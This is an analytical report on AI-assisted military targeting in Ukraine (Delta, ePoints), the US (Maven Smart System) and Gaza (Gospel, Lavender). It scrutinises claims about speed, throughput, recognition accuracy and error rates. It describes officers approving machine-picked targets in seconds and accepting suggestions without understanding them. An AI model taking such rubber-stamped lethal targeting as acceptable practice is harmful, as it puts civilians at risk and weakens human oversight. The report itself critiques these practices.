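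AI does speed up the search. UNITED24 Media reports an official claim that Delta's automatic detection identifies 70 percent of unique enemy equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds. Unlike most claims of speed, this one includes a detection rate, but a commander would also need to know the rate of false alarms. A program that finds 70 of 100 tanks might also mark five tractors as tanks, or 500. Human review is supposed to catch those errors, and Delta's video displays put an orange frame around objects that might be friend or foe.

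### Points for confirmed hits

A faster kill chain produces more strikes, so Ukraine needs to know what they achieve. Its Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints, gives units a reason to report this. Units upload videos of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and exchange the points for drones and other equipment in an online government market. They can also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, more than 400 units have joined the updated scheme and ordered over 33 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment in less than a year.

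The "assess" step has seldom received this much attention. In Vietnam, the Air Force relied largely on aircrews' reports to count trucks. Ukraine asks for at least two supporting videos, often one from the attacking drone and one from another drone that films the result. Brave1, the government agency that devised the competition, also verifies the hits, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. That takes the decision away from the crews, though Brave1 has its own interest in showing that the scheme works. Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched ePoints and is now defence minister, told the Guardian that the videos show which targets units hit, where and with what (*Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*).

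*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives 105,798 confirmed hits in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. These include shelters and downed drones as well as soldiers, vehicles and weapons. Janes reported that the government claimed more than 2,000 targets destroyed a day in August 2025, so the daily number appears to have more than tripled in under a year. Some of the growth may reflect wider reporting. A steady rise from January to June would mean about 900,000 hits in six months, but the ministry counts only 820,000 reports of results over the past year. The two series probably count different things.

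Video can confirm a hit but leave other questions about it open. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) opens with a submission whose first video shows a Russian soldier seeing the drone, throwing his hands above his head and running before the picture cuts out. The second shows him lying motionless. Together the videos are good evidence that he was hit, but they don't make clear whether he was trying to surrender.

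The scheme also influences what crews attack, partly by design. In autumn 2025 officials doubled the points for killing or seriously wounding a soldier. Fedorov said that year that an infantryman was worth 12 points, although the full list of point values is secret. For example, suppose a crew has a one-in-two chance of hitting a soldier and a one-in-four chance of hitting a truck worth 20 points. Attacking the truck earns an average of five points a flight. Attacking the soldier earns an average of three if he is worth 6 points and six if he is worth 12, so after the change a crew that wants points should switch to the soldier. The chance of getting usable video affects the choice in the same way, which favours targets in the open over those under trees or inside buildings.

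Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, says the change happened because Russia had pulled its equipment back and was sending small groups of infantry forward. That is plausible, and it makes it hard to separate the effect of the points from the effect of having more soldiers to shoot at. Officials can also correct point values that were set badly. A drone pilot is now worth twice as many points as an infantryman, and officials have added incentives for reconnaissance. Fedorov says that units stop competing when Russia launches an offensive.

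Goodhart's law still applies. Military analyst Michael Kofman warned that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and that Ukraine also needed to strike deeper behind the front. Crews have less reason to use drones on those deeper targets if hitting nearby soldiers earns more points. The published descriptions also mention no points for calling off an attack on a doubtful target, which may be the right decision but produces no video of a hit.

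### The argument for speed

Christian Brose, a former staff director of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, made the case for a faster chain in *The Kill Chain* (2020). He was by then an executive at Anduril, a company that sells military AI. Brose reduces the chain to understanding, deciding and acting. He argues that China has built forces to break the American chain while the United States has kept buying small numbers of expensive ships and aircraft. The general argument, which officials now make in similar terms, has four premises:

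1. Targets move, so a slow attacker misses them.
2. The side that strikes first loses fewer people.
3. Rivals, China above all, are shortening their own chains.
4. AI can shorten ours.

Andreasen describes how a target vehicle can enter cover or leave a weapon's range while a report passes between headquarters. Myronenko gives the same reason for replacing the 72-hour process, and American pilots had the same trouble with Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991.

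Striking first can also plausibly save lives, since a destroyed gun can't fire again, but only if the strike hits the right target. The fast strike on al-Mansur in 2003 killed about 18 civilians but not Saddam Hussein. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Méheut and Konovalova that the side able to decide faster would have the advantage in the war. It is unclear how much of Ukraine's success comes from speed. Its drones have helped bring Russian advances to a near standstill, yet Kofman judged the two sides' drone capabilities roughly equal at the tactical level. Numbers, skill, jamming and Russia's heavy losses in infantry attacks also matter.

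Murray warned that a fight with Russia or China would not allow "tens of minutes" between identifying a target and hitting it. Breaking Defense's report of his talk contains no times for either country's forces. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says Russia is developing an equivalent to Delta, though she thinks Ukraine is still ahead. If both sides become equally fast, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to check their targets. A commander might still have to speed up, because being the only slow side could be worse.

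The claim that AI accounts for the faster times is the hardest to assess. Much of Delta's speed comes from a shared map and delegated authority, which would help even without automatic detection. The Army relied more on AI at Yuma, but it introduced new data links at the same time. A fair test would run the same engagements on the same network with and without the AI, and record errors as well as times.

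Britain has accepted the argument too. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors and weapons by 2027. The British Army had already taken an early version, Asgard, to Estonia for trials that May. Méheut and Konovalova report that at a NATO exercise in Estonia the same year, Ukrainian drone units using Delta destroyed NATO formations in simulation. That result should worry NATO armies, but the reporters give no times for the simulated strikes, and the Ukrainians had far more experience of drone warfare as well as better software.

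### How long the target stays

Whether a faster chain catches more targets depends on dwell time, which is how long a target stays where a weapon can hit it. A launcher that stops for ten minutes will escape a 20-minute chain, but a 20-second chain can catch it if a sensor detects it early enough for the weapon to arrive.

If a sensor is equally likely to detect the launcher at any moment of its stop, and the weapon always hits a launcher that is still there, the share of launchers hit is 1 − *T*/*D*, where *T* is the time from detection to impact and *D* is the dwell time. The share is zero when *T* is longer than *D*. In the table, *T* is each decision time plus the 80-second shell flight assumed earlier.

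| Detection to order | Launcher stays 10 min | Launcher stays 30 min | Fixed building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 0% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 min | 37% | 79% | 100% |
| 2 min | 67% | 89% | 100% |
| 20 sec | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 sec | 85% | 95% | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from cutting the time to a few minutes. Going from 20 seconds to ten adds only about two percentage points for the ten-minute launcher, because the shell's flight already takes up most of the total time.

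The same arithmetic gives the share of targets lost when staff take longer to verify them. If staff take two minutes instead of 20 seconds, they have 100 more seconds to check what the object is and who is near it, but they lose about one in six of the ten-minute launchers and one in 18 of the 30-minute launchers. Sometimes that loss is too great, for instance when the launcher is about to fire at a city. With a fixed building, an attacker loses nothing by taking the extra time unless the reason for striking is temporary, such as a meeting inside.

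Real launchers can be harder to catch than the table suggests. Valery Romanenko, a Ukrainian aviation expert, estimated in Ukrinform's *Only 30 minutes to get job done* that an attacker has about 30 minutes to detect and destroy a Russian Iskander missile system once its command vehicle deploys. An Iskander may be far beyond artillery range, and Myronenko says a long-range weapon can take the whole half hour just to prepare for launch. In that case, cutting the decision to 20 seconds would not help much, and keeping a missile ready to fire would help more.

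### The Pentagon's missing yardstick

Since 2019 the Pentagon has tried to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across all its services under a concept now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). Project Convergence was the Army's contribution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined CJADC2 for more than two years and interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands. Its April 2025 report, *Defense Command and Control*, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its investments or track progress towards its goals. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for the work for fiscal year 2025.

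The original promise was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people in the department now largely saw this as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024, the Pentagon set out 12 functions for the connected systems, which GAO considered an improvement. But officials at several commands still couldn't explain how their own projects contributed. Many analysts were still copying data by hand between systems. Excessive classification slowed data sharing, and officials knew of no one assigned to fix it.

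GAO did find promising experiments, but their results mostly concern throughput, and none of the figures cited here is an error rate. Central Command reported a tenfold increase in the targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, the source of the claim that 20 people with Maven could match 2,000, had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and believed AI might raise this to 5,000. It also reported a "600 percent improvement in software efficiency" after 62 updates, but GAO does not define efficiency.

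GAO recommended a framework for measuring progress, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a plan for the obstacles that no one was responsible for resolving. The Pentagon accepted the last two and partly accepted the first, saying that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would eventually provide the information. GAO then listed all three as open and said it would update their status once it had confirmed what the Pentagon had done.

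In a move towards clearer ownership of CJADC2, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials in March 2026 to consider a permanent programme office, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related targeting network. A single office could at least require every service to time targeting between the same two points and to report how many of its targets turned out to be wrong.

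## Maven Smart System: 20 people doing the work of 2,000

The most repeated claim about AI in targeting comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, the US Army headquarters that hoped to go from 55 targets a day to 5,000. About 20 of its people, using the Maven Smart System, reportedly matched a cell that drew on more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from exercises, and the researcher who published it did not explain how the match was measured.

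### From sensor feed to strike order

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with algorithms for drone video. The Maven Smart System is the software that targeting staff see on their screens. Palantir, a data analysis company, built it after Google left the programme following protests by its employees. The models that recognise objects in pictures come from other parts of Project Maven, and their results are fed into Palantir's software.

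The software first puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, author of *Project Maven* (2026). People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult these on separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places.

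Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. They also flag changes, such as a build-up of equipment that may indicate a new base. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones. An outline can protect a school only if the underlying data lists it as one.

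An analyst reviews each detection and accepts or corrects its label. Targeting staff narrow the accepted detections to lawful, valid targets and prioritize them. For each target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The request then goes up the chain of command, and after approval the order goes to the firing unit. Staff watch the result through the same sensor feeds and can store their battle damage assessment in the system.

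Officials often describe the gain by counting the systems merged. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the sequence used to need eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In September he put the number at "six, eight, ten", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. He also said that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with the detections already marked. That is a large improvement in the find step, but the time saved there doesn't include deciding whether to attack.

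The volume of imagery is a strong argument for using machines here. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Nobody would hire that many, so in this part of the chain the software mostly examines pictures that people would never have opened. That is useful, but it makes comparisons with earlier staff numbers difficult, because the earlier staff were not doing the same work.

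### What language models added

In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to classified networks. A language model works mainly with text and with detections already made by other models, while computer vision finds objects in images. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.

Analysts can ask the system questions in plain English and get answers drawn from reports and sensor data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help an analyst interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with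 allies, a notoriously slow process.

Air Force Times goes further and reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, the software does some of the work that belongs to military lawyers in the target step. CSIS's account of Palantir's unpublished documentation describes no such tool, but its list of features is not exhaustive.

Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials cited by Terrill in Military Times. No staff could read that much, so analysts depend on the software to find the relevant pages. The page count doesn't measure how often the software misses one.

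### How Maven spread

In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that Maven's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, disconnected the software soon after it arrived in 2017. More than half of its detections were wrong. But during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, and the troops gradually found uses for the software.

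The XVIII Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Corps used it to find Russian targets and passed them to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. The Corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. These are among the few published daily counts from a real war, although they don't show how many of the points Ukraine attacked or what was there.

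NATO bought its own version of Maven in the spring of 2025. By then the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Between those months, the US air campaign against Iran increased demand, and the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, reports that the Army is adding it to training and education. In October the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands.

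Staff presumably sign up because the software saves them trouble, so the growth in users is good evidence that it does. But many use it for work unrelated to strikes. The Marines, for instance, now file their situation reports through a Maven application.

### The exercise behind the ratio

The claim about 20 people first appeared in August 2024 in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco (2024) wrote that the Corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had shown it could "match the performance" of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

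The Corps had done this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that, according to the Pentagon, began in 2020 as a tabletop game in the headquarters basement and now takes place three times a year. Participants practise the whole sequence from finding a target to firing at it, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets.

Probasco does not define "performance", and the sentence has no endnote. The Corps might have matched the cell's speed, its number of targets or its accuracy. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the Corps in the early years of the exercises, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, so "performance" most likely means speed or output. The difference matters because the 2003 cell was fast but inaccurate. None of the 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders killed the intended person, so matching the cell's accuracy with 20 people would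 be much less impressive than matching its speed.

It is also unclear whom the 2,000 figure counts. Staff that the cell "benefitted from" did not necessarily work in it. They may have included much of the surrounding headquarters and intelligence analysts elsewhere. The Air Force's summary lists 152 urgent strikes on leaders and suspected weapons sites. Even if the cell handled several times that many fleeting targets in all, it is hard to believe that 2,000 people worked on nothing else.

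The 20 are the people in the cell. Probasco saw engineers from the software companies working beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. At least 21 companies helped to build it, and some interviewees thought the true number was closer to 70. She doesn't say whether the 20 include any of these engineers, or the people elsewhere who supplied satellite images and maintained the models. If the 2,000 include everyone whose work the old cell used, a fair ratio would also count everyone whose work the new cell used.

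Two other estimates suggest how much of the hundredfold gain the software could explain. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, said that before such tools, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. By Amdahl's law, software that reduced the collecting time to zero would make them 1/0.03, or about 33, times faster. At that rate, 60 people could do the work of 2,000, three times the number claimed. An article on a personal website, *Project Maven*, cites a lower estimate by a senior targeting officer in the Corps, that one analyst could process about 80 potential targets an hour with Maven and 30 without. At that rate, 2.7 times faster, the work of 2,000 people would take 750.

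Both estimates are rough, and the second comes second-hand from a weak source. A well-designed system can also remove whole jobs, such as carrying data between offices, and neither estimate accounts for this. Still, given the gap between them, many of the 2,000 people were probably doing work that the exercise did not reproduce.

Probasco had good access but was not an outside auditor. CSET worked under an agreement with the Corps, which supplied data and let the team attend training. Her brief is about how the Pentagon bought and developed good software quickly, and she says the details of its use were not the focus. The ratio appears in the background section to show why the subject matters. Maven probably did let the Corps do the work with far fewer people, but the brief doesn't support a figure as exact as a hundred to one.

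### How the claim changed in retelling

Later writers made the comparison firmer than the original.

| Source | What the 20 did | The 2003 side |
|---|---|---|
| Probasco, 2024 | Matched the cell's performance | The cell "benefitted from" over 2,000 staff |
| Army Times, 2024 | Managed the same workload | The cell used over 2,000 staff |
| Vision of Humanity | Handled an equivalent workload | 2,000 personnel managed it |
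| CSET, 2026 | Accomplished the same thing | It "had required a team of 2,000" |

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* appeared within weeks of the brief and replaced its word "performance" with "workload", which implies that someone had counted the targets each team handled. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* repeated "workload". In a 2026 paper on uses of AI beyond targeting, CSET itself wrote that the job had "required" 2,000 people, although the original brief did not show that the older cell needed everyone it drew on.

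None of these writers presents the exercise as a wartime result, but some discuss it close to the war in Iran. CSET goes from the 20-person team to the bombing of Iran within two sentences. CSIS opens its explanation of Maven with the first day of that campaign and later calls the ratio the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. A reader could easily conclude that a 20-person team had handled wartime targeting. The sources give no staffing figure for the targeting in Iran, so we don't know whether the reduction in staff seen in the exercise also occurred there.

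### Tenfold, fivefold, 1,000 and 5,000

An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain, according to CSIS. Multiplied, the two gains would make targeting 50 times faster. The NGA has produced computer-vision models for Maven, so the official was in a position to know but also had a reason to favor high figures.

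GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's account, reports what appear to be the same gains as numbers of targets. The system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 a day with them. The official spoke of speed, but these figures measure throughput, which can rise even if no target is processed faster.

Several similar numbers are in circulation, and they count different things.

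| Number | Period | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Day | Targets the Corps processed | Result of one operation, reported by GAO |
| 70 to 267 | Day | Points passed to Ukraine | Wartime counts, Kraus |
| About 1,000 | Day | Targets "processed" before language models | Stated capacity, GZERO Media |
| 5,000 | Day | Targets "processed" with language models | Stated capacity, GZERO Media; for the Corps, a hope reported by GAO |
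| 1,000 | Hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | Hope of Army leaders, Probasco |

The hourly figure is a goal and includes targets that officers reject. Army Times wrote "1,000 targets per hour" in its headline but "1,000 tactical decisions an hour" in the article. A full day at that rate would produce 24,000 decisions, almost five times the highest daily capacity anyone has claimed. The daily figures of 1,000 and 5,000 are best read as the number of candidate targets that the system and its users can process, whether or not commanders approve them. Nobody cited here says that commanders approved 5,000 targets in a day.

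The reported gains also don't fit together exactly. If the Corps had started at 55 targets a day, a tenfold gain followed by a fivefold one would bring it to 2,750; it would have to start at 100 to reach 5,000. CSIS also describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the earlier capacity. The number of strikes depends on aircraft and munitions as well as software. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI", although she had separately confirmed that US forces were using Maven.

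The largest improvement on record is in a single step, passing a target's location to the unit that will fire on it. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open at a base in North Carolina. The system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the Corps' deputy commander, said in 2024 that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, and that the Corps could now do it in under one. MeriTalk (2024) quotes him describing the exercise's original purpose as passing targets found by AI to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain".

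The 743 minutes, however, came from a first attempt with unfinished software. Officers with radios and a map could surely have passed on a tank's position in less than 12 hours. The comparison therefore shows how much the Corps improved its own system. Measuring the system's speed advantage over the manual process it replaced would require timing that process too.

### How often the software recognises a target

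The best-known accuracy figures for Maven also date from 2024. In US military tests reported by Bloomberg, the system correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts with the Corps. Air Force Times adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the training images came disproportionately from deserts, and accuracy dropped elsewhere.

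The 60 percent figure could be the share of real targets that the system found or the share of its labels that were right. Tech Brew explains it in terms of not mistaking a truck for a tree, which suggests the second meaning. In that case, 40 of every 100 labels were wrong, and a bus or a barn could end up on a target list.

On that reading, the number of errors that get through depends heavily on the analyst who validates the labels. Suppose the software labels 100 objects and gets 60 right, and an analyst judges each label correctly 84 percent of the time. The analyst accepts about 50 of the correct labels and about six of the wrong ones, so roughly 11 percent of the accepted labels are wrong. If the analyst accepted every label, 40 percent would be wrong. If bad weather reduces the software's accuracy to 30 percent, about 31 percent of the accepted labels are wrong even if the analyst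 is still right 84 percent of the time. The real result would probably be worse, because fog hides the same details from the analyst as from the software. Later checks should catch some of these errors before a strike.

The software's confidence does not reliably indicate whether it is right. In 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental targeting program, separate from Maven, that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," he said, and he blamed the training data.

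These figures are out of date, because developers worked with the Corps in 90-day cycles of changes and tests, and the current software is many versions newer. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but it gives no recognition rate, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since. Tech Brew and Air Force Times were still quoting the 2024 tests when they covered the war with Iran in 2026. Critics who present those numbers as current have weak evidence, as does anyone who claims that the problem has gone away.

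Recent doubts come from Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate concerns small drones at the front, so it can't be applied directly to Maven. It is also lower than the official Ukrainian claim of 70 percent for Delta, and the gap may reflect different sensors or easier targets. Matviyuk wants drones to need less human help, and he thinks automatic targeting works well against large offensives in which vehicles move in the open. But his company leaves the final decision to an operator to avoid hitting civilians.

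In 2024, Cogbill gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA, a military communications association, and said the Corps would welcome anything better. He also warned that AI "could lead you to the wrong conclusion".

### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of the software argue that it saves time gathering data and leaves judgement intact. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people still validate the labels. The argument is plausible. If an analyst needed an hour for each target and spent 58 minutes collecting data, as Cukor's estimate implies, software could remove those 58 minutes without shortening the two minutes of analysis. The analyst could spend ten minutes on analysis and still handle six times as many targets.

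The defenders offer little evidence on whether anyone uses the time like this. CSIS relies on Cukor's recollection and Palantir's description of its own product. CSET says that AI could make ammunition supply and daily air planning faster, with fewer people, "while maintaining quality and human judgement". These are proposals for future systems, and CSET acknowledges that they would bring new risks. Neither organisation cites a test that compares the quality of decisions with and without the software.

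The evidence on the other side is also thin, but it comes from a user. An Army targeting officer who was sceptical at first told Manson he came to agree with the algorithm's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, he had little view of why the machine had flagged each target. The estimate of 80 targets an hour also suggests less scrutiny, since it allows an analyst 45 seconds for each target, compared with two minutes at the old rate of 30. Some of the lost 75 seconds was surely clerical work, but the estimate doesn't show how much.

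Other soldiers were less compliant. Probasco reports that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy decline, and that soldiers who noticed a model performing poorly in changed weather worked with the developers to improve it. These soldiers had engineers nearby and could see that something was wrong, but an officer with 45 seconds for each target may not notice a problem.

The programme should already have better evidence than these anecdotes. It hired a company called MORSE to test the software continuously, and analysts do every validation on a screen that could record how long they looked and whether they said yes. Probasco publishes no results from MORSE's tests. She urges senior leaders to judge such projects by "measures of effectiveness rather than measures of performance", meaning by whether the work achieved its purpose, but the ratio of 20 to 2,000 is a measure of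 performance.

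## Gaza: counting targets produced per day

Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's military until January 2023, said it had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza but had produced 100 in a day with AI. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel used the same methods in a much larger war. Israeli intelligence officers have since said anonymously that they hardly checked some of the targets, which the military denies.

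### One system for buildings, another for people

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants, according to officers who used it. Both are decision-support systems, and in every account a person approves the attack.

The Gospel serves a targeting directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts that the military created in 2019. According to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on how people move. The software then suggests sites that may be linked to an armed group. Reserve officers have described its screen as a queue in which each site has a probability score and analysts start at the top.

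Abraham (2024) revealed the second system in *‘Lavender’*, an article for +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Its developers had trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

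Nobody outside the military knows the full list of inputs. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, describes a very similar machine. He writes that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for example, or often changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. Sariel wanted to remove what he called the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The Belgian research group GRIP (2025) traces the same ambition to a military modernisation programme that aimed to strike targets "within seconds" of detecting them.

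Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and concluded that Lavender, or a closely related system, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a group of people they have labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group. The software learns what the first group has in common and picks out people in the second who share it. Nobody has confirmed who in the second group is a civilian, so developers can't calculate from the training data how often the software is wrong. To find out, someone has to investigate a sample of the people it picks.

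Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerts them when that person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function.

| | The Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ranked suggestions of structures | Scores for people; the military says it only organises data about them |
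| Human step, according to the military | An analyst investigates, an intelligence officer approves, a commander decides on the strike | The same |
| Human step, according to unnamed officers | A quick look before each attack | For junior suspects, about 20 seconds to confirm that the target is a man, then a check of expected civilian deaths |

### Fifty a year and 100 a day

Kochavi made his comparison in a 2023 interview with the Israeli news site Ynet. He was describing the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, when the military first used the Gospel in an operation. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes him as saying "there were times in Gaza when we would create 50 targets per year".

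*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) annualises the daily rate to calculate an increase of 72,900 percent, but notes that Kochavi was counting targets produced, not strikes. The operation lasted only 11 days, so at 100 a day the directorate could have produced at most 1,100 targets, which would have taken 22 years at the old rate of 50 a year.

But the old rate of 50 targets a year is a poor baseline. "There were times" suggests that Kochavi had slow years in mind, and an army learns more about its enemy once fighting starts. In the 2014 war Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza. At the old rate, preparing them would have taken more than a century. Troops and aircrews presumably found many of them during the fighting, so the fair comparison for 2021 is an earlier war. +972 Magazine gives the number of targets struck in each war, so we can calculate daily rates.

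| Operation in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

In 2021, using the Gospel targeting software, Israel struck more targets a day than in 2014 but fewer than in 2008–09 or 2012. The military mainly wanted the software to keep striking for longer. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 the official in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the military could now produce targets faster than it attacked them.

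The directorate probably did not supply most of the targets attacked in the first weeks of the new war. On the war's 27th day, the military announced that it had attacked 12,000 targets and produced 1,200 new ones. If both figures cover the same period, the directorate was producing about 44 a day, less than half of Kochavi's rate. The rest would have come from older files, other parts of the army or a separate process such as Lavender.

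A member of the directorate's staff told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate" and that there was no time to examine each one in depth. Soldiers had complained of similar pressure as early as 2019, when the most productive teams could earn days off.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Abraham's sources said that before this war, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the military could lawfully kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to establish the man's role, his address and when he was there. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. The army had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who most of them were. Lavender supplied the names, and four of the sources said it marked about 37,000 people.

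About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army let them act on Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect and handled dozens a day. He checked only whether the person was a man, sometimes by listening to a recorded voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so this check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civilian.

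The 20 seconds covered only part of the approval, because officers also had to consider how many civilians the strike might kill. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. B. said that in the first week staff "didn't really count people" in each house, since they couldn't tell who was at home.

B.'s figures suggest that the number of names was not the only reason for such a short check. Checking fifty names at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes. At five minutes each, it would take a little over four hours, which is heavy but possible. Another officer defended the practice, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower, and accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong person.

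### What the 10 percent error rate measured

The error rate comes from a single check made before the army approved the lists. Intelligence staff manually investigated a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had picked and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people.

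Sampling error alone makes that number uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 2,400 to 5,000 people.

A larger uncertainty is whether the sample represented the final list. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed with "where you set the bar". People just above a lowered bar resemble known militants less than those at the top do, so a larger share of them will be civilians. Suppose staff drew the sample from a list of 20,000 people, 10 percent of whom were listed by mistake, and the army then lowered the bar to add 17,000 more, 30 percent of whom were listed by mistake. The full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 percent.

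The size of the list also gives reason to doubt that Lavender was still 90 percent accurate at the peak. A list of 37,000 people that is 90 percent accurate contains 33,300 militants. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so even if Lavender had found all of them, at least 3,300 others on the list would have had to belong to Islamic Jihad. That is possible, but it would be remarkable for software to find every member. More likely, the error rate had risen or the army was counting people who were not fighters.

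Abraham is inconsistent about what counted as an error. In one passage Abraham writes that the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10 percent were not in its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could count as a correct target under the first definition and an error under the second. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted such workers as correct. They were also comparing Lavender's choices with the army's own intelligence, which could be wrong.

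Even when Lavender correctly identified a militant, the army could also bomb someone else by mistake. B. said most mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. An earlier check of names would miss any phone that changed hands afterwards.

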